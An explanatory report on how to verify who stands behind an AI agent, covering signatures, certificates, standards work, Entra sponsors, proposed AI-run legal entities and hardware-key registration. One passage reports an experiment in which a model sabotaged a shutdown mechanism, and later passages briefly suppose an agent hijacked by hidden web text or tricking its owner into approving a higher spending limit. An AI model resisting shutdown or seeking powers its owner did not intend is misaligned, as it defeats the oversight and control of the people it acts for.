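# Verifying who stands behind an AI agent: hardware-key signatures, board resolutions, registrar ceremonies and sponsor bonds

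## How an AI agent is tied to a legal person

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions for someone, such as paying bills, writing to other people or changing records. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that agents are not legal entities. An agent cannot owe a debt or answer a lawsuit, so anyone who deals with one is ultimately dealing with its principal, and often cannot tell who that is. People, companies and state bodies can prove in several ways that they stand behind a particular agent. Such a proof is called an attestation, and anyone who uses it to decide whether to deal with the agent is a relying party.

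Three invented owners serve as examples. Ana runs a shopping agent that buys her groceries, shoes and train tickets. A freight company has a payments agent that settles invoices from hauliers and fuel suppliers. A customs ministry uses an inspection agent that requests documents from importers and can place a container on hold.

The people dealing with each agent need different things. A shop mostly wants to know that a real customer will pay for Ana's boots and won't disown the order later. The freight company's bank has more to lose, so it needs to know that the company exists, that the agent sending the instruction is the company's, and that somebody with the power to commit the company set the agent's limits. An importer who gets a demand from the inspection agent wants to rule out an extortionist posing as the ministry. If something goes wrong, a court needs records good enough to identify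 who the claim is against. For payments, *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) gives a similar list: who authorised the action, what mandate limited it, which counterparty the agent chose, whether the service was delivered, and how to reconstruct the transaction afterwards.

### Signatures, certificates and credentials

Nearly all of these proofs use key pairs. A key pair consists of a secret key and a mathematically linked public key, which the holder can share freely. Software uses the secret key to compute a digital signature on a message. Anyone with the public key can check the signature, but making a new one requires the secret key.

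A toy version of RSA, a signature scheme from the 1970s, shows how a shop can check an agent's order. Ana's agent has the public key (3, 55) and the secret key 27. It writes an order, "one pair of boots, €90", and a standard function converts the text to a short number, its hash. Suppose the hash is 13. The agent raises 13 to the 27th power, divides by 55 and keeps the remainder, which is 7. It sends this 7 with the order as its signature. The shop hashes the order it received and also gets 13. Then it cubes the signature (7³ = 343), divides by 55, and finds a remainder of 13. The two numbers match, so the shop accepts the order. If someone had changed €90 to €900, the shop's hash would have been different, say 41, and the check would have failed. With numbers this small, a forger could find a signature for the altered order by trial and error in a few minutes. Real RSA keys replace 55 with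 a number more than 600 digits long, which makes that search infeasible.

The match shows that whoever signed had the secret key and that nobody has altered the order since. Ana appears nowhere in the arithmetic.

The name comes from a certificate, a short file in which an issuer states that a certain public key belongs to a certain party. The issuer signs the file with its own secret key, and usually has a certificate of its own to show that it can be trusted. The freight company's bank might find that a commercial issuer signed the company's certificate, and that a root authority, whose public key the bank's software already holds, signed the issuer's. The bank checks each signature in this certificate chain, and checks whether any certificate has expired or its issuer has revoked it (withdrawn it early). The bank can't see how carefully the issuer checked the company before signing, and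 a careless issuer's certificates still pass the signature checks.

A verifiable credential is similar to a certificate but can carry any claim, not only a name. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) describes the three parties involved: an issuer who signs the claims, a holder who keeps them in a digital wallet, and a verifier who asks to see them. The customs ministry could give its inspection agent a credential stating that the agent acts for the ministry, that it may request import documents, and that its permission runs out on 31 December. The importer's software then checks the ministry's signature. A holder need not show the whole credential. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a survey of standards and their gaps, describes zero-knowledge proofs, which let an agent prove that it holds a valid credential without revealing the data inside.

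### Four questions that people run together

"Verified agent" can mean at least four things, and a product may provide one without the others. The table describes the freight company from the bank's point of view.

| Question | Usual name | What the bank asks | What a "yes" leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this applicant real? | Identity proofing | Does this company exist, and does the person opening the account come from it? | Whether today's caller is the party that passed the check |
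| Is this the same party as before? | Authentication | Does the message carry a signature from the key on file? | Whether that party may do what it is asking |
| May it do this? | Authority | Has the company allowed payments of €40,000 to new suppliers? | Whether this agent is the one with that permission |
| Which agent does it stand behind? | Identity binding | Is the agent that sent this instruction the company's? | Whether the agent kept to its instructions |

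People most often confuse authentication with authority. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) argues that knowing which software is making a request reveals very little about whether to allow it, and that a service can establish that an agent has authority for an action without learning who granted it. Ana's shop could work that way by accepting proof, with no name attached, that some card issuer has approved €90 for this agent. The bank could not, because the law requires it to know its customer.

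Many organisations do not yet authenticate their agents. Otsuka and colleagues cite industry figures in which only 21.9% of organisations treat their agents as identities in their own right, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys. An API key is in effect a long password that a program sends with each request. If ten agents share one key, the server receiving a request cannot identify which of the ten sent it. In *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, a set of proposed best practices, Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) call static API keys an antipattern for agent identity because the keys convey no identity, are usually long-lived, and work for anyone who copies them.

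For the last row of the table, Chan and colleagues supply the definition. Identity binding, in their account, is a process with two parts:

1. authentication of an identity;
2. linking that identity to an agent, to one instance of an agent, or to its actions.

Chan and colleagues use "authentication" in a broader sense than the table's, one that also covers identity proofing. They compare binding an agent to a person with the way licence plates and registries associate cars with drivers. The comparison is apt partly because a plate doesn't show the driver's name, and they stress that linking an identity to an agent need not make it public. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it for legal action, much as internet providers hand over subscriber details in a criminal investigation. They also distinguish binding from certification, which covers an agent's properties and behaviour,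 as a roadworthiness test does for a car, and from agent IDs, which are closer to serial numbers.

The comparison is weaker in one respect, because software is easy to copy. Otsuka and colleagues note that anyone can copy a model or a key indefinitely, and that nothing cryptographic distinguishes the copies. So it matters what the identity is attached to. Chan and colleagues attach it to the instance, meaning one running copy that serves a particular user and has its own history, memory and tools. Two customers of the same shopping service then have two agents, even though the underlying model is identical. Chan and colleagues leave open how finely actions should be linked to an identity, but they suggest linking groups of actions, since linking every mouse click is probably infeasible. For Ana's purposes, the natural unit is the completed order.

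Ramil and colleagues argue instead that each agent should derive an identifier from its own key, and that a separate signed delegation should connect the agent to a human. Their reason is that agents fork and vanish at machine speed across platforms that share no registrar. The identifier solves the authentication problem, but it does not help identify a legal person until someone checks the human behind the delegation.

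### From action to agent to principal

A person harmed by an AI agent's action has to trace the action to the agent, and then the agent to its principal. Suppose an agent orders €30,000 of lorry tyres from a dealer and names a freight company as its principal. The dealer delivers the tyres to the address in the order but isn't paid, and the address turns out to be a rented yard that is now empty.

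In one version of the story, the link from action to agent is missing because the order reached the dealer through a booking platform where several hundred customers' agents share an API key. The freight company admits that it has an agent on the platform but denies that its agent ordered any tyres, and the dealer has no evidence to the contrary.

In another version the dealer has a signature. The order checks out against a public key, and the same key signed three enquiries the month before, so the dealer knows which agent it dealt with. But the company's name came from a profile written by whoever runs the agent. The freight company denies knowing anything about the key, and the dealer can trace the order no further. Current practice has the same weakness. In A2A, Google's protocol for communication between agents, each agent publishes an "Agent Card" listing its skills and its operator.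 Otsuka and colleagues point out that these cards are self-declared, so a malicious operator can publish whatever card it likes. A signature on the card protects it against tampering but doesn't show that its contents are true.

Either way, the dealer has no one to sue, since the agent itself cannot be a defendant. With both links in place, the dealer could sue the company but might not win, because the company could still argue that the agent went beyond its authority. Chan and colleagues claim only that binding could, as a starting point, provide evidence that an agent entered a contract on behalf of a particular principal.

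The chain is often longer than this. The payments agent may pass a currency conversion to a second agent, which buys exchange rates from a third. OAuth, the standard behind most "allow this app to access your calendar" screens, handles a single handover well. An extension issues tokens that name the user and the agent in separate fields, so the agent no longer has to pass itself off as the user. According to Otsuka and colleagues, no production-ready standard lets every service in a longer chain trace a request back to the person who started it. They say this is because no widely deployed token carries a verifiable record of the whole chain, and because services have no common vocabulary for permissions, so software cannot check that each handover narrowed the agent's powers.

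### Where the standards stood in late 2026

Otsuka and colleagues reviewed about 80 sources for their April 2026 survey and graded the main standards. Among the protocols only one family, WIMSE and SPIFFE, earned the grade "available". It issues short-lived credentials to running programs, and the payments company Block uses it in production together with OAuth. OAuth on its own, A2A, and the Model Context Protocol (which connects agents to tools) all came out as "partial". SAML, an older sign-on standard that presumes a human at a browser, failed. The survey ends with five gaps:

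- checking that an action matches what the principal meant;
- accountability through chains of delegation;
- the integrity of an agent's identity;
- opaque and weakly enforced governance;
- the cost of keeping all this running.

The survey's conclusion that more engineering alone will not close these gaps seems too pessimistic for the narrower job of finding someone to answer for an agent. No credential will stop a correctly authenticated agent from going astray, for instance when hidden text on a web page hijacks it. But for this job a credential only has to identify who is responsible, much as a licence plate identifies a car's owner without predicting how anyone will drive. Of the five gaps, the delegation gap most directly leaves a victim with no one to sue.

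In April, the best practices from Kasselman and colleagues, who include engineers from OpenAI, Amazon's cloud division and Okta, were one group's submission to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. By September an IETF working group had adopted the text, which is still a draft and is now called AIMS. It treats an agent like any other running program, with exactly one identifier and a short-lived credential that ties the identifier to a key. The language model inside the agent must never have access to the credentials, so that nobody can persuade it to reveal them. The identifier is unique within a "trust domain", in practice some organisation's own systems. A stranger needs other evidence to learn which legal person runs those systems.

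There were already many proposals by the time the IETF met in San Francisco in November 2026. Flanagan (2026) wrote a field guide to them, *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?*, partly because two independently developed proposals were both named AAuth. The OAuth working group had spent the autumn asking whether its old assumptions still held for software that acts with little human involvement. In *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*, Flanagan (2026) cautions that discussing a proposal in the group does not make it a standard. At a joint session in San Francisco, engineers were still debating whether OAuth's identifiers refer to a piece of software or to one running instance of it.

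In May, Kühlewind (2026) argued in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* that existing logs and authorisation tools each capture a fragment of what happened, and that nothing joins the fragments across organisations to show who initiated an action and under what authority. The IETF declined Kühlewind's request for a meeting in July but held a session on the tyre dealer's problem in November. The agenda set aside half an hour for open discussion of scope and charter and ruled out presentations of draft solutions, which suggests the work is at an early stage.

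The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at a similar stage. Its February concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (NIST, 2026), asked what would count as strong authentication for an agent, and whether to tie agent identities to particular hardware, software or organisational boundaries. The paper drew more than 600 responses. In October, NIST followed it with a blog post on design principles, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) presented the feedback on 10 November, when the demonstration project that the responses were meant to inform was still only planned.

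### Three owners, three methods

These standards mostly cover the agent's end of the chain. Verifying the principal requires older tools, and the right one depends on who the principal is. The three below come from separate proposals and practices.

Ana is an individual with no supporting paperwork, so a hardware key suits her. This is a small device, or a chip in her phone, that holds a secret signing key and is designed not to release it. She approves her agent with a touch, and the shop checks the resulting signature. The device's maker can also sign a statement that the key is held in such hardware (key attestation). Someone must still have verified Ana's identity at some point.

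A hardware key alone cannot establish the authority the bank was asking about, because a valid signature would show only that someone had the freight company's device. That person might be a clerk with no power to commit the firm. Companies act through their directors, so a board resolution, the directors' recorded decision, can provide that authority. It can name the agent, set its payment limits and specify which officer may sign for it.

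The ministry has no board, and its agent makes demands of people who never chose to deal with it. A registrar is useful here because it verifies the ministry through a fixed, recorded procedure, registers the agent under the ministry's name and lets importers look up the entry. Otsuka and colleagues report that China already keeps official records of public-facing AI services, though these do not yet amount to records of each agent.

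The methods are easy to combine. A registrar could require the freight company's board resolution before registering its agent, and have the authorised officer sign the application with a hardware key. All three methods also work for a sponsor, someone who agrees to take responsibility for an agent without necessarily owning it.

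## Who should answer for an agent: owner, operator or sponsor

Suppose the tyre dealer's records are reliable this time, and the signature on the order leads to an agent that does belong to the freight company. The company says a software house built and runs the agent. The software house blames the model, and the AI company that trained the model refers the dealer to its terms of use. All three excuses are partly true, because each firm controls a different part of the agent. The dealer needed to know before delivering the tyres which firm would pay if the order went wrong.

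The table separates five roles, with the freight company's payments agent as the example.

| Role | Definition | In the example | What it can control | What it can pay for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Controls the agent, and can change it or switch it off | The freight company | Spending limits, approved suppliers, whether the agent runs at all | Losses up to the company's own assets |
| Operator | Runs the agent day to day | The software house | Servers, keys, logs and updates | Losses from its own mistakes, often up to a cap in its contract |
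| Model provider | Supplies the AI model inside the agent | The AI company | The model's training and filters, and who may have an account | Large sums, though it rarely agrees to |
| User | Gives the agent a particular task | A clerk in accounts | The wording of a request, sometimes the approval of a payment | Very little |
| Sponsor | Agrees to answer to outsiders for the agent | The freight company or its parent | Whatever the owner lets it control | Whatever it has promised |

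One party can hold several roles. Ana is the owner, user and principal of her shopping agent, while the shopping service operates it. The clerk uses the payments agent but isn't its principal, because the agent spends the company's money on the company's behalf.

Sponsorship comes from a promise, whereas the other roles follow from what somebody does. A parent company can sponsor a subsidiary's agent without having any part in running it. Such a sponsor can compensate a victim but can't prevent the harm, so a careful one would ask the owner for at least a way to switch the agent off.

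### Owners and sponsors in Microsoft Entra Agent ID

Microsoft's Entra system manages who and what can log in to an organisation's services. Its Agent ID product gives AI agents their own identities and divides responsibility for each agent among an owner, a sponsor and a manager. Microsoft's documentation describes the owner as a technical administrator, typically a developer, who manages the agent's settings and credentials. The sponsor is a business person, such as a product manager or team lead, who is accountable for the agent's purpose and decides whether the organisation still needs it. The manager can request access for the agent's user account but cannot change or delete the agent.

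Whoever creates an agent identity must give it at least one sponsor. Owners are optional and can be software. A sponsor has to be a user or one of a few kinds of group. An agent can have up to 100 sponsors, including at most five groups, and every member of a sponsoring group gets full sponsor rights. A large organisation could easily end up with several hundred sponsors for one agent, each assuming that someone else is watching it.

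Sponsors can disable an agent, request access for it, change its list of sponsors and delete it, but they can't change its credentials or settings. Owners can do all of this, and can also restore an agent that a sponsor has deleted or erase it permanently. Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent on whether a sponsor may re-enable a disabled agent, which would matter quite a lot after a security incident. One passage reserves this power for owners, while another lists it among the sponsor's powers.

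When a sponsor leaves the organisation, the sponsorship passes automatically to that person's manager, according to Microsoft's *Manage agent identities in your organization*. Administrators can set up workflow tasks to email the manager and any co-sponsors and to carry out the transfer. Microsoft's *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios* warns that if they don't, the sponsorship transfers without notice. The tasks were still in public preview in May 2026, according to *Troubleshooting — Control 2.26*, a third-party guide for administrators.

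A person can therefore become a sponsor in Entra without agreeing to it, either by inheriting a subordinate's agents or by creating an agent and naming nobody else. This is tolerable because Microsoft's sponsor answers only to an employer. Nothing in the role commits the product manager to pay an outsider, so the bank would still need the freight company itself as sponsor. The company can use the Entra record to find the employee who was supposed to be overseeing the agent. An organisation can also use Entra to separate the decision to keep an agent from the ability to change its credentials, which limits the damage that one careless or dishonest employee can do.

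### Four hard cases

The definitions are hard to apply to the freight company, whose agent was built by a software house on another firm's model. The owner is whoever can immediately change the payment limits and switch the agent off, whatever the contract calls them. If the freight company has those controls, it is the owner and the natural sponsor, and it can try to recover its losses from the software house if bad code caused them. If only the software house can change the limits, it is the owner, even though the agent spends the freight company's money. The bank would then want both names, or would insist that the freight company get its own off switch. The model provider is a poor sponsor in either case. It could close the account, but it can't tell whether a haulier's invoice is genuine, and sponsoring every agent built on its model would make it an insurer for all its customers.

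Agents that start other agents are harder to trace. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a householder in 2030 who taps "Yes" when an assistant offers to speed up the internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a cluster of cheap open-source agents, which use a crowd-sourced mapping service. Three months later the FBI arrives because the home network has been piggybacking on a defence contractor's network. The cheap agents no longer exist, and nobody recognises the one that approved the connection.

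A reasonable rule is that an agent has the same sponsor as the agent that started it, and never has wider permissions. Entra has part of this rule: when software creates an agent identity with no user involved, it must name a user or group as sponsor. But the rule covers only the household's own agents. The assistant didn't start the mapping service's agents, so the service would need its own sponsor, and the FBI would need a record of where one set of agents handed over to the other.

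Suppose thirty members of an online forum share an agent that buys and resells old synthesisers. Each has put in €20 and knows the password, so any of them can change the agent or switch it off. That makes all thirty owners, but the forum isn't a company and has no bank account. In *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* (2023), a federal court in California let people who had lost money in a hack proceed against holders of a crypto project's voting tokens, on the theory that the holders were partners in an informal partnership. Partners can be personally liable for the whole debt, so if a court treated the forum as a partnership, a member could owe far more than €20. If sellers insisted on a named sponsor, the group would have to find a volunteer or form a company. A seller could reasonably take the lack of a volunteer as a warning.

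The last case is an agent with no willing owner. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone can copy them. Suppose somebody starts an agent on a copied model, rents a server with cryptocurrency and abandons it. The developer can't recall the weights. The hosting firm can switch the agent off, but it is hard to call the firm the owner, because it never gave the agent instructions and probably doesn't know what it is doing. The person who started the agent is responsible in any ordinary sense, but may be hard to find. A sponsor requirement wouldn't produce a sponsor here, but it would give shops, banks and hosting firms a reason to refuse the agent. The hosting firm's refusal matters most, because the agent can't run without a server.

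### The case for requiring a sponsor

The argument that every agent should have a sponsor has four premises:

1. nobody can sue an agent;
2. somebody benefits from what the agent does;
3. that somebody can take precautions against harm;
4. naming them makes them take those precautions.

Premise 1 is true today, but legislatures could change it. They invented companies, which people routinely sue, and they could create something similar for agents. This would help the tyre dealer less than it seems to, because a judgment against an agent is worth only as much as the agent's own assets, and somebody has to supply them. The proposals for doing this, discussed below, all keep a person or a company behind the agent.

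The problem with premise 2 is that an agent may benefit too many people, or nobody. The AI company earns something from every request, the software house earns its fee, and the hauliers get their money on time. The abandoned agent may not benefit anyone. But a sponsor requirement needs only one beneficiary who is well placed to answer for the agent, and tracing the payments usually identifies a candidate. As Arbel and colleagues point out, an agent needs computing power whatever its goal is, so normally somebody is paying for servers. The premise fails for an agent that earns or steals the money for its own servers.

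Arbel and colleagues themselves raise a serious objection to premise 3. They imagine a legal system that could punish only Wal-Mart when one of its employees goes on a murderous rampage. The company often couldn't have foreseen the rampage, whereas the employee could have prevented it by not doing it. They think agents are similar, because training, hidden instructions, stored memories and the user's request all shape what an agent pursues, and no human controls all of these. They argue that making a person pay for harm they couldn't have prevented deters nothing.

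This seems about half right. The freight company can't predict everything its agent will do, but it can cap payments, restrict them to known suppliers, require a clerk's approval above €5,000, or not use an agent. A company that has to pay even for accidents it couldn't have prevented also has a reason to run fewer risky agents. The dealer also wants to be paid for the tyres, whether or not the payment deters anybody.

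Premise 4 is the least secure. A named person may be abroad, dead or broke, or may be a straw sponsor who lent out a name for a fee. The Entra manager who inherits an agent without being told is named on the record but takes no precautions. The evidence for the premise is mostly by analogy, for instance with the rules that make banks identify their customers. One indirect sign that naming has some effect is that Arbel and colleagues expect people who make or use agents to prefer, other things equal, that nobody can trace the agents back to them. Those people would have no reason to care if being named had no consequences for them. But naming someone probably works best when there is also money to pay claims, which is the purpose of capital requirements and bonds.

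### Putting a company around the agent

Two proposals from 2026 would let people sue something other than the agent's owner. The more theoretical one is the "A-corp", or algorithmic corporation, of Arbel and colleagues, a legal entity that humans own and AI systems run. It can hold property, make contracts and go to court in its own name.

Its purpose goes beyond finding a responsible human, which Arbel and colleagues call "thin" identification and which is the tyre dealer's problem. "Thick" identification means dividing AI systems into separate agents with stable goals, so that the law can penalise the agents themselves. They illustrate the difficulty with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either behaves badly, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If each is content as long as one of them gets what she wants, Anna will willingly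 confess to Betty's crimes, and the law has to punish both. So a fine deters only if it falls on everything that shares the goal behind the offence.

That is why it makes sense to group AI instances by shared goals and not by model or running copy. Two copies of the same model may be rivals if one has instructions to book a flight to Istanbul and the other a flight to Copenhagen, while models from three different companies may be working towards the same end. Arbel and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that resisted shutdown did so more often after a warning that the machine held their only copy and that they would never run again. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models care about their copies, but the evidence is weak because the warning also makes the shutdown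 sound more drastic.

Officials can't determine a model's goals by inspecting it, so the A-corp relies on property instead. The entity owns the money and computing power that its AI systems need, and one or more of those systems hold its master key. If a keyholder shares full control with a system that has different goals, that system will soon spend the money on them. A keyholder should therefore share the master key only with systems whose goals match its own, and give the others limited tokens. One token might let a copy inspect network settings but not change them, while another might let a copy approve purchases of up to $100. A-corps that share control with the wrong systems run out of money and close, so in time the survivors should behave much like single agents.

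The theory requires AI systems to know their own goals, recognise the goals of others and plan around the risk of running out of money. Arbel and colleagues accept that systems will often get this wrong and expect competition to eliminate the failures. But an A-corp whose systems exhaust its assets by fighting over them will also leave unpaid bills, so people like the tyre dealer would bear part of the cost.

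Other parts of the design would help the dealer whether or not the theory about goals is correct. Every act of an A-corp would have to carry its digital certificate. Any act with the certificate would legally be the A-corp's, and the A-corp couldn't plead that a sub-agent had exceeded its authority, as the freight company could have done about the tyres. The A-corp would need identifiable human owners, disclosed when it forms, and a change of owner would take effect only once it was publicly recorded. The owners would normally risk only what they had put in, although courts could go after their personal assets in cases such as fraud or inadequate capital. Somebody would still have to verify the owners at formation and at each change of ownership, and the dealer's software would check the certificate on each order, but neither check would require verifying or counting the AI systems inside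 the A-corp.

### Delaware's artificial intelligence company

Delaware, which has nearly 2.3 million businesses on its register according to Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, has a more concrete plan. In July Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, presented the "artificial intelligence company" (AIC), which an AI agent manages day to day. They argue that software will run businesses anyway, and that a supervised trial is better than driving it offshore and onto anonymous infrastructure. Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State and would chair the committee that admits companies to the trial. Nay runs Norm Ai, which leads the partnership developing the framework. Stan (2026), in *Delaware AIC*, called these overlapping roles the catch.

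The Delaware General Assembly's draft bill of 2 June, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), gives each AIC exactly one "member", who serves as its owner. The AI agent manages the business and must document each action in a signed record. The agent is legally presumed to have intended its actions and the consequences an ordinarily prudent person would have foreseen. If the AIC loses its AI manager, the member must appoint a replacement within 30 days and personally run the business until the replacement is in place.

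The member doesn't owe the AIC's debts just for being its member. If the AIC has adequate capital, the member is also protected from claims that the AIC was only the member's instrument. Even then, the member loses this protection if it used the AIC for fraud or a wilful violation of law, or allowed business that it knew or should have known was outside the AIC's stated purpose. The draft also counts a violation as wilful if the person should have known that the law prohibited their conduct.

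Delaware would still have to verify the member, and the draft is weaker here than the A-corp. One AIC can't be a member of another, which rules out the simplest way of stacking AI-run companies. Another part of the draft allows individuals to be members, but applicants to the trial must be Delaware entities, so Ana would have to form a company before applying. That company could be a limited liability company (LLC), and Arbel and colleagues cite Delaware's LLC statute as an example of one that doesn't require owners to be disclosed. Before dealing with anyone, the AIC must give them its member's name and contact details and a registration number. They would then know whom to name in a lawsuit, but that might be an LLC whose owners are unknown.

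The state would know more than the dealer, because applicants must identify a human contact and disclose criminal convictions of their key personnel. The Delaware General Assembly's draft exempts application records from public disclosure. It doesn't require the form to ask who owns the applicant, though the committee could add that question. The AIC's registered agent, the firm that accepts legal papers for it, would have to follow state rules on verifying the identity of its contacts. Oddly, the draft limits trials to dealings with "counterparties", which it defines as entities and not individuals. Read literally, the draft would let an AIC sell tyres to the freight company but not boots to Ana.

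The proposal was still a draft on 19 November, when Quinn reported that nobody had introduced it in Delaware's General Assembly. Spotlight Delaware, a local news outlet, expects that to happen in 2027. The bill would then need the votes of three-fifths of all members in each house, and the trial programme would last 30 months. James Comer, chair of the US House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor on 26 October to request documents about safety assessments and the industry's involvement, and warned that his investigation could lead to federal legislation. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports the letter and a comment by Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, who found the liability shield too generous.

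Other lawyers doubt the shield for different reasons. Jenkins (2026) asks why anyone would want an entity that protects the owners of a dangerous AI, and notes that the commentator Ann Lipton questions whether it would protect them at all. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez stress that the shield exists only inside the trial, for participants who follow the rules, and that criminal and consumer-protection law still apply in full. Even so, an AIC's member promises much less than a full sponsor would. A bank that wanted more would have to ask the member for a separate guarantee, as banks often do with the owners of small companies.

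### Responsibility by conduct

Some lawyers think the focus on entities and sponsors is unnecessary. Arbel and colleagues quote one, Jack Balkin, who sees the key question as how to allocate rights and duties among human beings when AI causes harm. The law can do this by looking at what each person did, without requiring anyone to sign up in advance.

Article 25 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) sets out when responsibility for a high-risk AI system, such as one that screens job applicants, passes from one firm to another. Most of the duties fall on the system's "provider", usually the firm that developed it. But another firm becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. For example, a staffing agency that sets a general-purpose chatbot to ranking applicants takes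 on a provider's duties, including risk management and technical documentation, even though it didn't train the model. The original developer is no longer the provider of that system, but it must still cooperate and supply information unless it had clearly specified that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one.

Such a rule is attractive because nobody can avoid it by declining to sign or by passing the duty to a straw sponsor. It also works well for agents that one firm builds for a client on another firm's model, because the duties fall on whoever made the relevant change. For the forum members and their synthesisers, a court could ask who gave the agent the instruction that caused the loss.

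It would do little for the tyre dealer, however. Article 25 covers only high-risk systems, which probably excludes all three example agents. Even the ministry's agent may not qualify, because the Act's recitals keep customs authorities' administrative systems out of the law-enforcement category. The article also allocates regulatory duties, not compensation. Above all, a rule based on conduct doesn't identify the person it applies to. It makes whoever started the abandoned agent fully responsible, but the victim still doesn't know who that was.

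A court can use conduct to decide after the event who was at fault, but a dealer with a lorry-load of tyres needs to know beforehand who will answer for the agent. The AI Act doesn't rely on conduct alone. Article 22 requires a provider from outside the Union to appoint a representative inside it, by written mandate, before making a high-risk system available there. The representative deals with the authorities on the provider's behalf, but must give up the mandate if it has reason to think the provider is breaking the rules. A sponsor who could leave on those terms would be of limited use to the dealer.

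## Hardware-key signatures by individual owners

Ana will usually be her own sponsor. Her hardware key can be a security key, a device about the size of a door key that plugs into a computer. Yubico's YubiKey is the most common kind. No standard yet covers the whole procedure, so the version below combines existing features of security keys with registration steps from *Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026), a proposal for a worldwide register of AI agents.

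### Registering an agent with a security key

1. The device generates a key pair on its own chip. The secret key stays there, and Ana's computer receives only the public key.
2. The device issues a certificate for the new key, and the registrar checks that the certificate chain leads back to the device's maker.
3. The registrar sends a challenge, a long random number that it has never used before.
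4. Ana's computer displays a statement about her agent. She enters her PIN and touches the device.
5. The device signs the statement and the challenge together. The registrar checks the signature and records that this key stands behind this agent.

Step 2 is key attestation. Without it, the registrar would know only that somebody has a secret key, which might be in an ordinary file that malware could copy. Yubico's *PIV Attestation* describes how this works on a YubiKey that uses the PIV smart-card standard. Each device leaves the factory with an attestation key and a certificate for it from Yubico. The device uses this key to sign certificates only for other keys that it generated itself. If Ana copied a key from her laptop onto the device, the device would not sign a certificate for it.

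The certificate also gives the device's serial number, its firmware version and the rules for using the key. The key may need a PIN for every signature, once per session or not at all. It may need a touch for every signature, one touch for all signatures in the next 15 seconds, or no touch. A registrar that wants a person at the device should reject keys that never need a touch. If Ana replaces the factory attestation key with her own, the registrar's check will fail, and she can't restore Yubico's key.

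Estonia's national ID cards show why a registrar should want evidence that a key was generated inside the device. According to the University of Tartu, the researcher Arnis Paršovs discovered that the manufacturer Gemalto had generated some cards' secret keys outside the cards, which breached the security requirements. The clue was a pair of cards with similar public keys, which shouldn't occur if each card generates its own. The newspaper Postimees reported that about 12,500 such cards were still in use two weeks before the deadline for replacing them. A chip with key attestation would not have certified those keys. Attestation wouldn't help if the chip's maker misused its own attestation keys, so the registrar has to trust Yubico as well as the device.

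### The statement, field by field

Ana's statement might look like this.

| Field | Ana's entry | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Authorisation of an AI agent | Reuse of a signature that Ana made for something else, such as an email |
| Owner's key | The public key from her device | Doubt about which key to check the signature with |
| Agent's key | (3, 55), the toy key that signed the boots order | Another agent presenting the statement as its own |
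| Permitted acts | Buy groceries, shoes and train tickets | The agent taking up synthesisers |
| Limits | €150 an order, €600 a month | Large losses |
| Registrar | The registrar's name | A different registrar accepting a copy |
| Challenge | The random number from step 3 | Someone replaying an old signature |
| Expiry | 31 March 2027 | A forgotten agent keeping its powers |

Drake requires similar fields in any signed request to change an agent's registration: the agent's identifier, the requested change, the keys or registrars it affects, the challenge and an expiry. This list omits the permitted acts and limits because Drake's registry leaves permissions to other systems.

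When the agent orders boots, it sends the shop the signed order and Ana's statement. The shop checks the order against the agent's key, the statement against Ana's key, and Ana's key against the registrar's records. Then it checks that €90 for boots is within the limits. It can enforce the €150 limit per order, but it can't tell whether the agent has already spent €580 elsewhere this month.

*MAGIQ* (Avizheh, Mallick et al., 2026) proposes a way to enforce some running totals with cryptography. Owners certify their agents' public keys and sign limits on what the agents may do. To cap a conversation at five messages, the agent picks a secret number and hashes it five times in a row, and the owner signs the final result. With each message the agent reveals the previous number in the chain, and the recipient checks that hashing it gives the number the recipient already has. After five messages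 the agent has no numbers left, and it can't make more because nobody can run a hash backwards. The scheme only counts messages and sessions, so for a monthly spending limit Ana still needs somebody who sees every payment, such as her bank.

### What the signature proves

If the registrar requires a PIN and a touch for every signature, and all the checks succeed, it knows that someone who had the device and knew its PIN touched it and caused it to sign this exact statement. It also knows that this happened after it sent the challenge and before the answer arrived. This is quite strong evidence against a remote attacker. A thief in another country who has all of Ana's passwords still can't produce the signature without access to her device or computer.

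The signature doesn't prove Ana's legal name. Shops sell security keys without asking for identification, and the serial number identifies only the device. A registrar has to check names separately.

Ana's signature also does not prove that she understood the statement or consented to it freely. Most security keys have no screen, so she reads the terms on her computer, and she can touch the key to sign without having read them. A caller posing as her bank could also talk her through every step, and the signature would still be valid.

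Malware can also trick her into touching the key. It might display a login page for her email while sending the device a statement that authorises a stranger's agent. If the key allows further signatures for 15 seconds after a touch, the malware can let her sign what she intended and then get a second signature without another touch. Drake accepts that malware on the right machine may be able to use a protected key without extracting it.

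AI agents make this worse, because Ana's agent may run on the same computer as the software that asks for her signature. An agent that was trying to raise its spending limit, or that an attacker had hijacked, could request a touch of her key just when she was expecting to give one. Showing her the statement on a separate phone would help. A registrar could also notify her and wait a day before a new agent's permissions took effect. The delay would be acceptable because she would do this only once or twice a year.

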